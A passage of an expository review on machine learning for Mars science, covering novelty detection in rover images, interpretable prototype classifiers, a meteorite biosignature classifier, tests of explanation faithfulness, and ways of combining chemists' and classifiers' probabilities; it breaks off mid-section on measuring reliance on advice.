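The published scores for variational autoencoders at finding novel minerals in Mars rover images are more modest than Scharf's review *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests. Scharf describes the method as apparently "highly efficacious".

The main dataset comes from Mastcam, Curiosity's mast-mounted camera, which photographs the ground through filters for different wavelengths. Two experts reviewed 477 images and marked the regions they considered geologically novel. The researchers cut the images into small tiles, using 9,302 typical tiles for training and 426 typical and 430 novel tiles for testing. The best autoencoder in the original comparison had an AUROC of 0.705. Stefanuk and Skonieczny later improved on the earlier methods by more than 7 percent.

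Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *VAD4Space*, tried seven newer methods, all of which use features from a network trained on everyday photographs. Besides the balanced test, they ran one in which only 5 percent of the tiles were novel. They then repeated it after novel tiles had slipped into the training set, making up 5 percent of it. The table shows the AUROC in each case:

| Method | Balanced test | 5% novel | 5% novel, contaminated training |
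|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| FastFlow | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PaDiM | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CFA | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| RD4AD | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SimpleNet | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| STFPM | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

PatchCore, which scored highest on clean data, stores pieces of typical images and measures the distance from each new piece to the closest stored piece. Its score of 0.81 is clearly better than 0.705, but Genilotti and colleagues didn't compare it with Stefanuk and Skonieczny's autoencoder, so the gain over the best earlier method is probably smaller. PatchCore also used only the red, green and blue channels, although meteorites and mineral veins may stand out mainly in the near-infrared.

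With contaminated training data, PatchCore did worse than guessing. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its memory. Once PatchCore stores pieces of novel images as typical, similar novelties have a close match and get low scores. On images of the Moon, the same contamination barely affected PatchCore (0.65 to 0.64), so a team can't assume that a method robust on one dataset will be robust on another. STFPM oddly rose from 0.51 to 0.70 with worse training data, which may mean that results vary a good deal between training runs.

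The contamination test is relevant to MOMA because its training spectra came from an archive that included calibrations and faults. If some of the faulty spectra remain in the training set, a detector may treat similar faults on Mars as normal.

Even on clean data, a detector's alerts are less reliable when novel samples are rare. In the test with 5 percent novel tiles, PatchCore's average precision was 0.16. This means that roughly one in six of the tiles it ranked highly was novel, compared with one in 20 in a random order. That could still save a team time, but most alerts would be false alarms.

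### When the novelty is the rover

A detector can also correctly identify novel features that are of no use to a geologist. *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations* (Horton, Kerner and colleagues, 2021) calculated the Mahalanobis distance for every pixel in about 900 Mastcam sequences and displayed the results as heat maps. The highest-scoring pixels typically showed parts of the rover. Moving shadows also scored highly, because the camera takes the pictures for different filters one after another, and a shadow that moves between pictures creates a false rainbow.

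Stefanuk and Skonieczny note that the rover makes four of the eight kinds of "novel" geology in the Mastcam dataset, including drill holes and piles of dumped powder. Similarly, *Automated Discovery of Anomalous Features in Ultra-Large Planetary Remote Sensing Datasets* (Lesnikowski, Bickel and Angerhausen, 2024) found that all ten views of the Apollo 15 Lunar Module were near the top of its anomaly ranking of lunar images. This confirms that the method finds unusual things, and it would help somebody looking for lost spacecraft.

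The Mastcam heat maps picked out a ring around a rock. The ring was almost invisible in the colour photograph, and scientists suspected that it was a thin layer of brighter dust. A team has only five to ten hours to analyse new images before sending the next commands, so a map that shows where to look is more useful than a score for the whole picture.

For MOMA, the equivalents of rover parts would be contamination, leftover calibration salt and instrument faults. The team would want to know about these anyway, but the software would be easier to use if it recognised the known ones and listed them separately.

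The risk is greater if a spacecraft uses novelty scores to decide what to transmit. *Laser-based mass spectrometry for the detection of signatures of life* (2026) proposes running autoencoders and similar methods on board to pick out spectra worth sending to Earth in full. That saves scarce transmission time, but scientists might never see the full data for an unusual sample that got a low score.

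### How DEMUD shows what is new

*Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations using DEMUD* (Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that finds unusual samples and explains what is unusual about each one, which a novelty score alone doesn't do. DEMUD models the items the user has already reviewed and selects the remaining item that the model reconstructs worst. After the user reviews that item, DEMUD adds it to the model and repeats the process. Similar items then get low scores, so the user isn't repeatedly shown the same novelty.

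The model consists of an average $\mu$ and a small set of patterns $U$ that describe how the reviewed items vary. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of a new item $x$ and the residual $r$, the part left over, are

$$\hat{x} = UU^T(x-\mu)+\mu, \qquad r = x-\hat{x}$$

The novelty score is the length of the residual $r$. Suppose the reviewed spectra have three peaks with average heights of 10, 5 and 0, and the only pattern is that the first two rise and fall together in a ratio of 2 to 1. A new spectrum has heights of 14, 7 and 6. The model accounts for the first two, so the reconstruction is 14, 7 and 0, and the residual is 0, 0 and 6. A chemist can see from the residual that the third peak is new.

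Wagstaff and colleagues tried DEMUD on infrared spectra from Mars orbit. Only 18 of the 26,500 spectra contained magnesite, a mineral that forms in the presence of water. DEMUD usually found one within about five selections, while random selection took 1,472. Ranking spectra by their distance from the average took 7,227, because many other spectra were farther from it. DEMUD's residuals were large at 2.3 and 2.5 micrometres, the wavelengths that identify magnesite, and small at 1.9 micrometres, where spectra throughout the dataset have a similar feature.

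Photographs need another step because Lee and Wagstaff described each image by thousands of numbers from inside a neural network, and people cannot interpret a residual made of such numbers. They used a second network to turn the reconstruction and the residual back into pictures. For a photograph of a yellow daisy, the reconstruction resembled a pile of lemons from an earlier selection. The residual showed the flower's dark centre and the texture of its petals, but little yellow, because the reconstruction already contained that colour.

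On 6,712 Curiosity images, this version found examples of all 25 classes within 300 selections. It also selected two pictures of the same ultraviolet sensor, taken 772 Martian days apart. The reconstruction of the second picture showed a clean sensor, and the residual showed the dust that had settled on it.

Lee and Wagstaff also tested whether the explanatory pictures help people. In an online survey, participants judged whether each of 20 images showed something new, and some also got the explanations. Of the 280 people who finished, those with explanations were more likely to notice three images that showed an unusual example of a familiar class, such as a bunch of very green bananas. But they were less likely to recognise that three other images showed a new type of object. They also answered "not sure" more often, though only about 1 percent of the time.

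All three of those missed objects appeared in the first five images. Lee and Wagstaff suspect that people hadn't yet learned to read the explanations, and suggest giving users more practice before they rely on them.

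## Inspecting the evidence behind a single classification

If a classifier gives an 87 percent probability that a spectrum comes from phospholipids, a scientist can ask which known samples the spectrum resembles, which of its peaks affected the probability, and how the classifier combined them.

As *Mapping the Edges of Mass Spectral Prediction* explains, chemists identify an unknown compound by comparing its spectrum with a library of known ones. The MOMA screen shows the most similar spectrum on file, so a chemist can check whether the new spectrum has a tall peak that the old one lacks. But a standard neural network doesn't compare the new spectrum with stored ones when it calculates a percentage. Even when the match on screen is close, the percentage could depend on a small peak that nobody noticed.

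A list of the peaks that influenced a classification would help a chemist judge whether to trust it. If the phospholipid percentage depended mainly on a peak at 133, where caesium from MOMA's calibration salt appears, the chemist would know to ignore the percentage. But the list would not show how each peak affected the result. A peak at 184 might raise the phospholipid score, lower the fatty acid score, or matter only in combination with another peak. Lee and Wagstaff describe the same limitation in maps that highlight the important parts of an image.

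A scientist who has the classifier's rule can recalculate the result by hand and see what would change it. The rule could still be wrong for anything outside the training set. In a large network, the rule consists of millions of numbers, too many for anyone to read, so some developers build classifiers whose last step is short enough to inspect.

### A prototype network for Curiosity's images

A prototype is a piece of a training example that a classifier compares with a new case and can show as its evidence. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, distinguishes methods that show matching parts of an image from methods that show a whole training case. Vasu, Lu and colleagues used matching parts in *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024). They wanted a network that could show its evidence to replace MSLNet, the Image Atlas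 network that labels Curiosity's photographs. Their design follows ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019.

An ordinary image network, such as VGG19, first turns the photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. The program compares every patch with ten prototypes for each of the 19 classes, or 190 in all. For each prototype, it keeps only the best match. In ProtoPNet, the similarity score for prototype $j$ is

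$$s_j = \ln\frac{d_j^2+1}{d_j^2+\epsilon}$$

where $d_j$ is the distance between the prototype and the closest patch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the score finite. With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, a distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69 and a distance of 0.1 gives 4.6. The program then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get the score for each class:

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j$$

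Softmax turns these scores into percentages. The scores depend only on the 190 similarities, so the last step is a sum that a person can check.

The prototypes are also lists of numbers, and training can change them until they no longer match anything in a real photograph. Every five passes through the training set, the program therefore replaces each prototype with the most similar patch from a training image of the same class, which lets it display the prototype as a picture.

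The prototypes' weights matter as much as their pictures. For a photograph of the target that Curiosity uses to calibrate its mast camera, two of the four closest prototypes showed the target and the other two showed rocky background. The background prototypes had weights of −0.45 and −0.44, so they counted as evidence against the answer. Without the weights, a user would probably assume that all four supported it.

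### The Sun mistaken for night sky

Vasu and colleagues show two photographs of the Sun, one labelled correctly by the network and the other labelled "Night Sky". The main evidence for the correct label was a bright, round shape, while the three closest prototypes for the mislabelled photograph showed empty sky. The researchers suggest that the network may have made this mistake because some training images of the two classes look alike, with large areas of empty sky.

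An invented example with two prototypes shows how this can happen:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for Sun | Weight for Night Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright disc | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Empty sky | 3.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The score for Sun is 1.5 − 1.5, or 0, and the score for Night Sky is 3.0 − 0.75, or 2.25. If these were the only classes, Night Sky would get a probability of 0.90, just enough for the Atlas to display the label. If the disc had matched its prototype better, with a similarity of 4.0, Sun would have been the more probable class, at 0.82.

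The explanation shows developers that the network needs to respond more strongly to the disc or less strongly to the sky around it. But a user can spot this mistake without an explanation, because the Sun is plainly in the picture. A chemist reading a mass spectrum from Mars may have nothing so obvious to compare with the program's evidence.

Some classes have much better evidence than others. For almost 80 percent of the Night Sky test images, the closest prototype came from the Night Sky class. For float rock (loose pieces) and layered rock, the figure was only 10 to 15 percent. Vasu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too little evidence to separate these two classes, or that they look too similar. A geologist who sees a "layered rock" label beside pictures of another class has good reason to check the photograph.

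The ten prototypes for a class can also be near-duplicates. Those for Night Sky came from at most about four different training images, so ten matches could be only four pieces of evidence. Penalizing similar prototypes during training made the Night Sky prototypes more varied and raised the network's test accuracy by about two percentage points. It made no difference for float rock, which already had the most varied prototypes.

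Prototypes sometimes expose mistakes in the labels. One image in a separate set was labelled "impact ejecta" but matched two prototypes of bright dunes, and it turned out to contain both ejecta and dunes.

It isn't always clear what a prototype represents. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) examines a related design called PIP-Net, which illustrates each prototype with the ten training patches that match it most strongly. Sometimes these patches don't all show the same thing, so a user can't tell which feature the new image is supposed to share.

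### What the explanations cost

Vasu and colleagues tested their networks on 600 images taken later in the mission than the training images. The table gives the results for VGG19, with the numbers of labels calculated from the percentages:

| Network | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy at 0.9 or above | Withheld | Labels shown | Wrong labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.3% | 85.6% | 12.0% | 528 | 76 |
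| Prototype | 75.1% | 82.5% | 19.8% | 481 | 84 |
| Prototype, temperature scaling | 75.1% | 94.5% | 63.3% | 220 | 12 |
| Prototype, vector scaling | 79.6% | 94.9% | 53.8% | 277 | 14 |

The prototypes lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points without the penalty for similar prototypes, which recovered about two points. Vasu and colleagues report a "minimal performance drop of 2.5 percentage points", but that figure is for the confident answers of a different network, ResNet18, and the same drop is 3.3 points in their table.

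With temperature scaling, 94.5 percent of the labels shown were correct, but the program withheld 63.3 percent of the images. Users would see 208 correct labels, compared with 452 from the ordinary network. Part of that loss comes from the scaling rather than the prototypes, but Vasu and colleagues did not scale the ordinary network, so readers can't tell from their table how much.

The published results for VGG19 are inconsistent. A single temperature either lowers the highest probability for every image or raises it for every image, so the share of images withheld should move in the same direction on every set. For VGG19, that share rose from 19.8 to 63.3 percent on the test images but fell from 21.0 to 14.6 percent on the validation images. For ResNet18, it rose steeply on both sets, which suggests that the VGG19 validation figure is the mistaken one.

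The prototype network does not seem to have reached the public site. Vasu and colleagues planned to run a user study, on questions such as how many prototypes to display, then calibrate the network's probabilities and deploy it. Their paper came out in March 2024. Two days later, in *Large Mars Model*, Rebbapragada, Kerner and colleagues (2024) still described the Atlas's networks as adaptations of AlexNet, an older design. They proposed a general-purpose Mars network that scientists could adapt to their own searches. In July 2026, the PDS Imaging Node search page let users filter Curiosity's images by class and confidence level, but had no option to see the evidence behind a classification. The node's news page, which runs to October 2026, doesn't mention the prototype network.

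### LifeTracer and the weight of naphthalene

Some classifiers are simple enough to interpret without prototypes. In *Discriminating abiotic and biotic organics in meteorite and terrestrial samples*, Saeedi, Buckner and colleagues (2025) describe LifeTracer, a program that distinguishes material produced by living things (biogenic) from material produced without them (abiogenic). They extracted organic compounds from eight meteorites and ten samples from Earth, including desert soils, shale and lignite. They separated the compounds with two gas chromatography columns in sequence, then analyzed them with a mass spectrometer.

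LifeTracer recorded 9,152 features, each a peak with a particular mass and a particular travel time through each column. For every sample, a feature is either present (1) or absent (0). The program then fits a logistic regression, which adds up the weights of the features that are present:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability that the sample is abiogenic, $x_j$ is 1 or 0, $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$, and $b$ is a constant. A weight of 0.7 would roughly double the odds that the sample is abiogenic, because $e^{0.7}$ is about 2, and a weight of −0.7 would roughly halve them.

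The strongest sign of an abiogenic sample was naphthalene, a molecule of two joined carbon rings, which LifeTracer found in seven of the eight meteorites. The strongest sign of a biogenic sample was a compound with the formula C₁₂H₁₈, found in one meteorite and six of the samples from Earth.

Each weight depends on which other features are in the model. Molecules break apart in the spectrometer, so one compound can produce several peaks that always appear together. LifeTracer's training penalises the sum of the squared weights. If the weights of two such peaks must total 0.8, two weights of 0.4 add 0.32 to the penalty, while a single weight of 0.8 adds 0.64. The training therefore splits the weight, and a compound with many fragments can look less important than it is. Saeedi and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping peaks with similar travel times, but they still ranked each group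 by its single largest weight.

A weight also doesn't identify the compound. Of the 140 groups found in at least two samples, specialists matched 31 to known organic compounds and gave 17 a tentative class. Another 23 remained unidentified, and 69 were spectral artefacts or contamination from the instrument. Setting the weights of those 69 to zero left the accuracy unchanged, which indicates that the program didn't depend on them. The second-strongest abiogenic sign is listed as a possible methyl biphenyl in the paper's main text but as 2-methylnaphthalene in a figure caption, and these molecules have different masses.

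"Absent" often means only that LifeTracer didn't detect the compound. When the team rechecked the raw data, they found 17 of the 31 identified compounds in additional samples, usually in smaller amounts.

### What eighteen samples can support

LifeTracer classified samples left out of training with just over 87 percent accuracy, or about 16 out of 18. A score of 16 out of 18 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 65 to 99 percent. Saeedi and colleagues repeated the test with ten random divisions of the data, which reduces the influence of a lucky split but doesn't add any samples. They chose logistic regression because it scored highest of the classifiers they tried, so the 87 percent figure may be slightly optimistic.

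Many features could seem informative by chance because each appears in only about two samples on average. If a compound turns up in two of the 18 samples at random, there is a 48 percent chance that both are meteorites or both are from Earth. With three samples, the chance that all are of one kind is still 22 percent. If a compound turns up in seven samples, as naphthalene did, the chance that all seven are meteorites is only about 1 in 4,000, so the evidence for naphthalene is much stronger than for most of the list.

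The compounds in meteorites passed through the first column earlier, but the paper's P-value for this difference, below $10^{-208}$, needs the same caution. The test treats all 18,545 peaks as independent evidence, when they came from 18 samples and many were fragments of the same compounds. The difference may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the P-value implies.

Even with many more samples, the weights would be hard to interpret, because the two groups differ in more than whether life produced their organic matter. The meteorites formed in space, and the other samples spent time in Earth's soil, water and air. Naphthalene might be scarce in soil because it evaporates easily or because microbes ate it. It also forms on Earth when fuel burns incompletely. None of the terrestrial samples represents lifeless chemistry on a planet's surface, which a team would most need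 to rule out on Mars.

The study supports the claim that these meteorites and terrestrial samples contain different mixtures of organic compounds, and it identifies compounds for chemists to examine in other collections. It can't show that naphthalene is a general sign of nonbiological chemistry, and it provides little basis for assigning a probability to a Martian sample.

### When an explanation looks right

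Networks without readable weights need a separate method to explain their answers. For images, this is often a heat map of the regions that seemed to influence the classification. For spectra, many researchers use SHAP, which estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction.

A heat map that highlights the object an expert would look at can be convincing even if it doesn't show what the classifier used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that an expert's outline records only where the object is. If a network recognises drill holes by the grey powder around them, a faithful map should highlight the powder, even though it would score badly against an outline of the hole.

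A better test is to hide the highlighted regions, starting with the most important, and see how quickly the stated probability falls. The reverse test starts with an empty image and adds the regions back. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied both tests to seven heat-map methods, using a network for detecting breast tumours in MRI scans. In the paper's example of a malignant tumour, every map made for the malignant class highlighted the tumour. In the reverse test, where a higher score means that the probability recovered faster, the Grad-CAM method scored 0.637, the GMAR method scored 0.531, and adding regions in random order scored 0.505. The uncertainty ranges for GMAR and random order overlapped, so a map can highlight the tumour and still be a poor guide to what the network used.

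The test's results can depend on how the regions are removed. When Poolpol and colleagues covered them with solid black, every method scored about the same as random order, probably because the network had not been trained on scans with black patches. When they removed the regions inside the network instead, the methods' scores differed clearly. The network was also only 57 percent accurate at sorting scans into three classes, so the ranking might change with a more accurate one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures of faithfulness and reporting where they disagree, because a method that ranks first on one measure may rank last on another.

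Another check is to replace some of the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on the trained values. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs this check on the last three layers of an image network. *SVD-Fusion CAM* includes a similar check because a method can do well on both the outline and deletion checks while being largely independent of the model.

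Researchers can test explanation methods on simulated spectra, where they know which peaks should matter. *SpecReX* (2025) uses simulated Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters laser light, with one peak that identifies the class and one that is irrelevant. SHAP marked the right peak but also enough others to obscure it, while the paper's own method isolated the right peak much more cleanly. Real spectra are harder to interpret because their peaks often rise and fall together. *SPEAR* (2026) warns that SHAP can then give high importance to several peaks when only one is physically responsible.

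No method for spectra is clearly the best. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026) compares a new method with established ones across eight datasets. Only one of its seven comparisons of faithfulness showed a significant difference, in favour of SHAP. With so few datasets, the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Some explanations pass the test of hiding the inputs they rank highest. In *ToxLens* (2026), which predicts whether molecules are toxic, hiding the 20% of atoms that SHAP ranked highest lowered the network's log-odds score by 0.55 on average. Hiding the same number of random atoms lowered it by 0.04. These changes would lower a stated probability of 0.87 to 0.79 and to just under 0.87, respectively. The researchers tested only ten molecules for each type of toxicity, but hiding the top-ranked atoms had the larger effect for every type.

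Prototype networks need testing too, even though the prototypes are part of the calculation. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, studied versions built on transformers, networks that mix information from across an image. The numbers for a patch showing a bird's wing can therefore contain information about its head. When the researchers passed each region through the network separately, ProtoPNet's accuracy on 200 bird species fell from 82.9 to 42.6 percent. Retraining raised it only to 54.3 percent. When they painted over a region instead, the evidence attributed to it still averaged 84 percent of the original.

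These figures don't apply directly to the Mars network, an older type that mixes information less freely. But a patch near the centre of VGG19's final grid can draw on pixels from across a standard-sized image, so the same problem is possible. Vasu and colleagues didn't test for it. A faithful explanation need not reduce accuracy much. Tomczyk and colleagues built a network that processes each part separately, and on the birds it was only 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the same network with mixing allowed.

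A MOMA team could adapt the hiding test to laboratory spectra of known samples. The team would remove the peaks that the explanation ranks highest, record the new percentage, and compare it with the percentage after removing random peaks of similar height. If both percentages fell by the same amount, the scientists would have no reason to trust the explanation for a Martian spectrum.

### Breaking up an ion to confirm a molecule

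Even a faithful explanation shows only why the classifier gave its answer. To find out whether phospholipids are present, the team needs a second measurement that doesn't use the classifier.

In tandem mass spectrometry, the instrument traps ions of one chosen mass, ejects the rest, breaks up the trapped ions and measures the pieces. MOMA's ion-trap spectrometer can do this. Suppose the first spectrum has peaks at 760, where a common phospholipid appears, and at 184, the mass of a typical phospholipid fragment. The two peaks could come from unrelated compounds. If the instrument keeps only the ions at 760, breaks them up and detects a peak at 184, that fragment must have come from an ion at 760.

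Other molecules can have a mass of 760, so the chemists would compare the whole pattern of pieces with that of a known phospholipid measured in the same way. Failing to find the piece with a mass of 184 would be weaker evidence against phospholipids, because the same molecule with a sodium ion attached breaks up differently, and Martian rock contains plenty of salts.

Somebody still has to choose the ion. *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* reports spectra of this kind from mixtures including beer, coal and a meteorite, with the instrument selecting the most intense ions. In a mineral-rich powder, those ions might all come from the rock, and the instrument would then never select a faint peak at 760. An explanation that marks the peak is useful even if it later proves wrong, because it gives the chemists something specific to test.

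The time a compound takes to pass through the gas chromatograph can provide another check. Saeedi and colleagues compared these times with those of pure standards, when standards were available, to confirm their identifications. An intact phospholipid is too heavy to pass through the column, but the oven might release its fatty acids. Finding them would support the identification but not prove it, because fatty acids also occur on their own.

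A good second measurement can outweigh the classifier. With a base rate of 2 percent, the classifier's probability of 0.87 falls to 0.12 after correction. If breaking up the ion gives a positive result for 90 percent of samples with phospholipids and 1 percent of those without, its likelihood ratio is 90, and a positive result raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.92. But the 1 percent has to hold for samples that the classifier has wrongly labelled as phospholipids. If half of those also test positive, the ratio is only 1.8 and the probability rises to 0.20. The laboratory should therefore measure the second test's false positive rate on these misclassified samples.

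## Combining a classifier's output with expert judgement

Mission scientists will usually have their own opinion of a spectrum. If a chemist puts the chance of phospholipids at 70 percent and the classifier gives 87 percent, the team needs a single figure to act on. The right figure depends largely on how much the two estimates are based on the same evidence.

### Opinions based on separate evidence

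If both percentages are calibrated, the chemist and the classifier used entirely separate evidence, and the prior probability of phospholipids was 50 percent, then Bayes' rule allows their odds to be multiplied. The chemist's 70 percent corresponds to odds of 2.33 to 1, and the classifier's 87 percent to odds of 6.69 to 1. The combined odds are 15.6 to 1, or a probability of 94 percent.

If phospholipids are rare and both percentages already allow for that, multiplying the odds counts the rarity twice. Dividing by the base-rate odds removes the extra count:

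$$\text{combined odds} = \frac{\text{expert's odds} \times \text{classifier's odds}}{\text{base-rate odds}}$$

The combined probability can be higher than either the expert's or the classifier's. Suppose 2 percent of samples contain phospholipids, the chemist gives a probability of 70 percent and the classifier gives 30 percent. The combined odds are 2.33 × 0.43 / 0.0204, or 49, which is a probability of 0.98. The classifier's 30 percent is strong evidence for phospholipids, even though it is below 50 percent, because it is far above 2 percent.

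*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5 percent, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1 percent.

### Opinions based on the same peaks

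Multiplying the odds gives the wrong probability if the chemist and the classifier relied on the same peak. Suppose the chemist's 70 percent comes entirely from a peak at 184, and the classifier has already made full use of that peak. The chemist's opinion then adds no information, and the probability should stay at 0.87. The same is true if the chemist had no opinion before seeing the classifier's answer and said 70 percent because of it.

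The error would be larger in the example with the rare phospholipids. If both estimates came from the same peak, the classifier's 30 percent would be a reason to lower the chemist's 70 percent, not to raise it to 98 percent.

A weighted rule can allow for the overlap. It uses the logarithms of the odds, which add where the odds themselves would multiply, and gives each source a weight. For an even base rate, the rule is

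$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_E \ln\frac{p_E}{1-p_E} + w_C \ln\frac{p_C}{1-p_C}$$

where $p_E$ is the expert's probability, $p_C$ is the classifier's, and $w_E$ and $w_C$ are their weights. For any other base rate, the team subtracts the logarithm of the base-rate odds from each source's log-odds before weighting, then adds it back once at the end. Two weights of 1 give the simple multiplication rule.

The best weights have a simple form if the two sources are equally good and their log-odds follow bell curves. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their log-odds among samples of the same class, each weight should be $1/(1+\rho)$. For the chemist's 70 percent and the classifier's 87 percent, this gives:

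| Correlation | Weight on each source | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Close to 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

When the correlation is high, the combined probability is lower than the classifier's own. If two equally good judges have seen nearly the same evidence, their answers differ mostly because of noise, so the best estimate lies between the two answers.

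If experts and the classifier have separately assessed samples of known composition, a team can use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict the correct answers, rather than guessing the correlation. The regression fits only two weights and a constant, so the 300 or so samples in the MOMA laboratory collection might be enough. The fitted weights also correct for an expert or classifier that is habitually overconfident. The weights would be less reliable on Mars, where the samples will be different.

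Good advice can make an expert's estimate worse if the expert ignores overlap, which Amin and colleagues define as the share of the AI system's evidence that the person already has. In a simple version of their model, a chemist estimates a quantity by averaging ten equally noisy peaks, and a program averages five. The chemist then combines the two estimates, weighting each by its number of peaks. If the program's five peaks are all among the chemist's ten, those five count twice, and the average squared error is 11 percent higher than if the chemist had ignored the program, even though the program made no mistake. Combining the estimates this way helps only if at least two of the program's peaks are new to the chemist.

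### What people do with an AI system's answer

In most experiments, the person decides how to combine the AI's output with their own judgement, and the results are often disappointing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations to compare different tasks. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

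Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on people working with AI systems. When people outperformed the AI system, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI system was better, adding a person lowered performance, with an effect size of 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, an AI system scored 73 percent, and people with its help scored 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI system 73 percent, and people with its help 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system's advice.

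Newer AI systems have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI system alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis excludes simple classifiers, so it is more relevant to a chatbot that discusses spectra than to MOMA's networks.

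A radiology experiment is the closest to the MOMA case because the doctors both saw probabilities and gave their answers as probabilities. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI system's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

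The AI system, a 2019 design, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their answers about 18 percent closer to its own, but didn't make them more accurate on average. The advice helped when the system's probability for a condition was near zero and did harm when it was in the middle of the range. The clinical history, which the AI system didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

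Agarwal and colleagues fitted a weighted log-odds rule to the answers of radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without the AI system. The weights were 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading and 0.26 for the AI system's evidence. A chemist using the same weights in the phospholipid example would go from 70 to only 78 percent after seeing the classifier's 87 percent.

The radiologists also treated the AI system's answer as evidence separate from their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. This helps explain why middling probabilities did harm. A probability of 40 percent may be well above a condition's base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will raise their own estimate. But if the AI system reached only 40 percent after assessing the same shadow on the X-ray, the radiologist may need to lower their estimate instead.

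Agarwal and colleagues conclude that for most patients it would be best to let either the radiologist or the AI system decide alone. A Mars team can't safely do the same. The radiology system had proved accurate on X-rays like those in the experiment, but nobody has tested the MOMA classifier on Martian rock.

### Letting a formula do the combining

A formula can sometimes extract information that people fail to use. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the radiologists' unaided readings with the AI system's probabilities. The combination had an AUROC of 0.88 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.85 for the AI system alone, and was more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists.

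*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on distorted photographs of 16 kinds of everyday objects and animals. The 145 participants made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images. The participants didn't see the networks' answers, and a statistical model combined each person's answer with a network's.

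With the correct answer controlled for, the correlation between a person's confidence and a network's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A less accurate network could therefore help a person more than a second person could. This advantage disappeared if the network was much worse than the person, and it was smaller when their errors were more alike.

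Confidence ratings improved the combination. The table shows the accuracy on the most distorted images, using a model that also learned which classes people and networks tended to confuse:

| Information combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 67.4% |
| Labels and the person's confidence | 70.1% |
| Labels and the network's probabilities | 73.8% |
| Labels and both | 74.8% |

The network's probabilities helped more, probably because they covered all 16 classes, while each person rated only one answer.

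Combining people with AI systems has a similar benefit in medical diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI systems made different errors.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists two conditions for a successful combination. The people and the AI system must make different errors, and each must be more accurate when more confident. Experts don't always meet the second condition. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), the experts' average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference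 that could easily be due to chance. A chemist's confidence in reading spectra might be a better guide to accuracy, but a team should check that before giving much weight to the chemist's estimate of, say, 70 percent.

### Measuring over-trust and under-trust

Over-trust means relying on a classifier more than its accuracy on the case warrants, and under-trust means relying on it less. Researchers often measure reliance by how far a person moves towards the advice:

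$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

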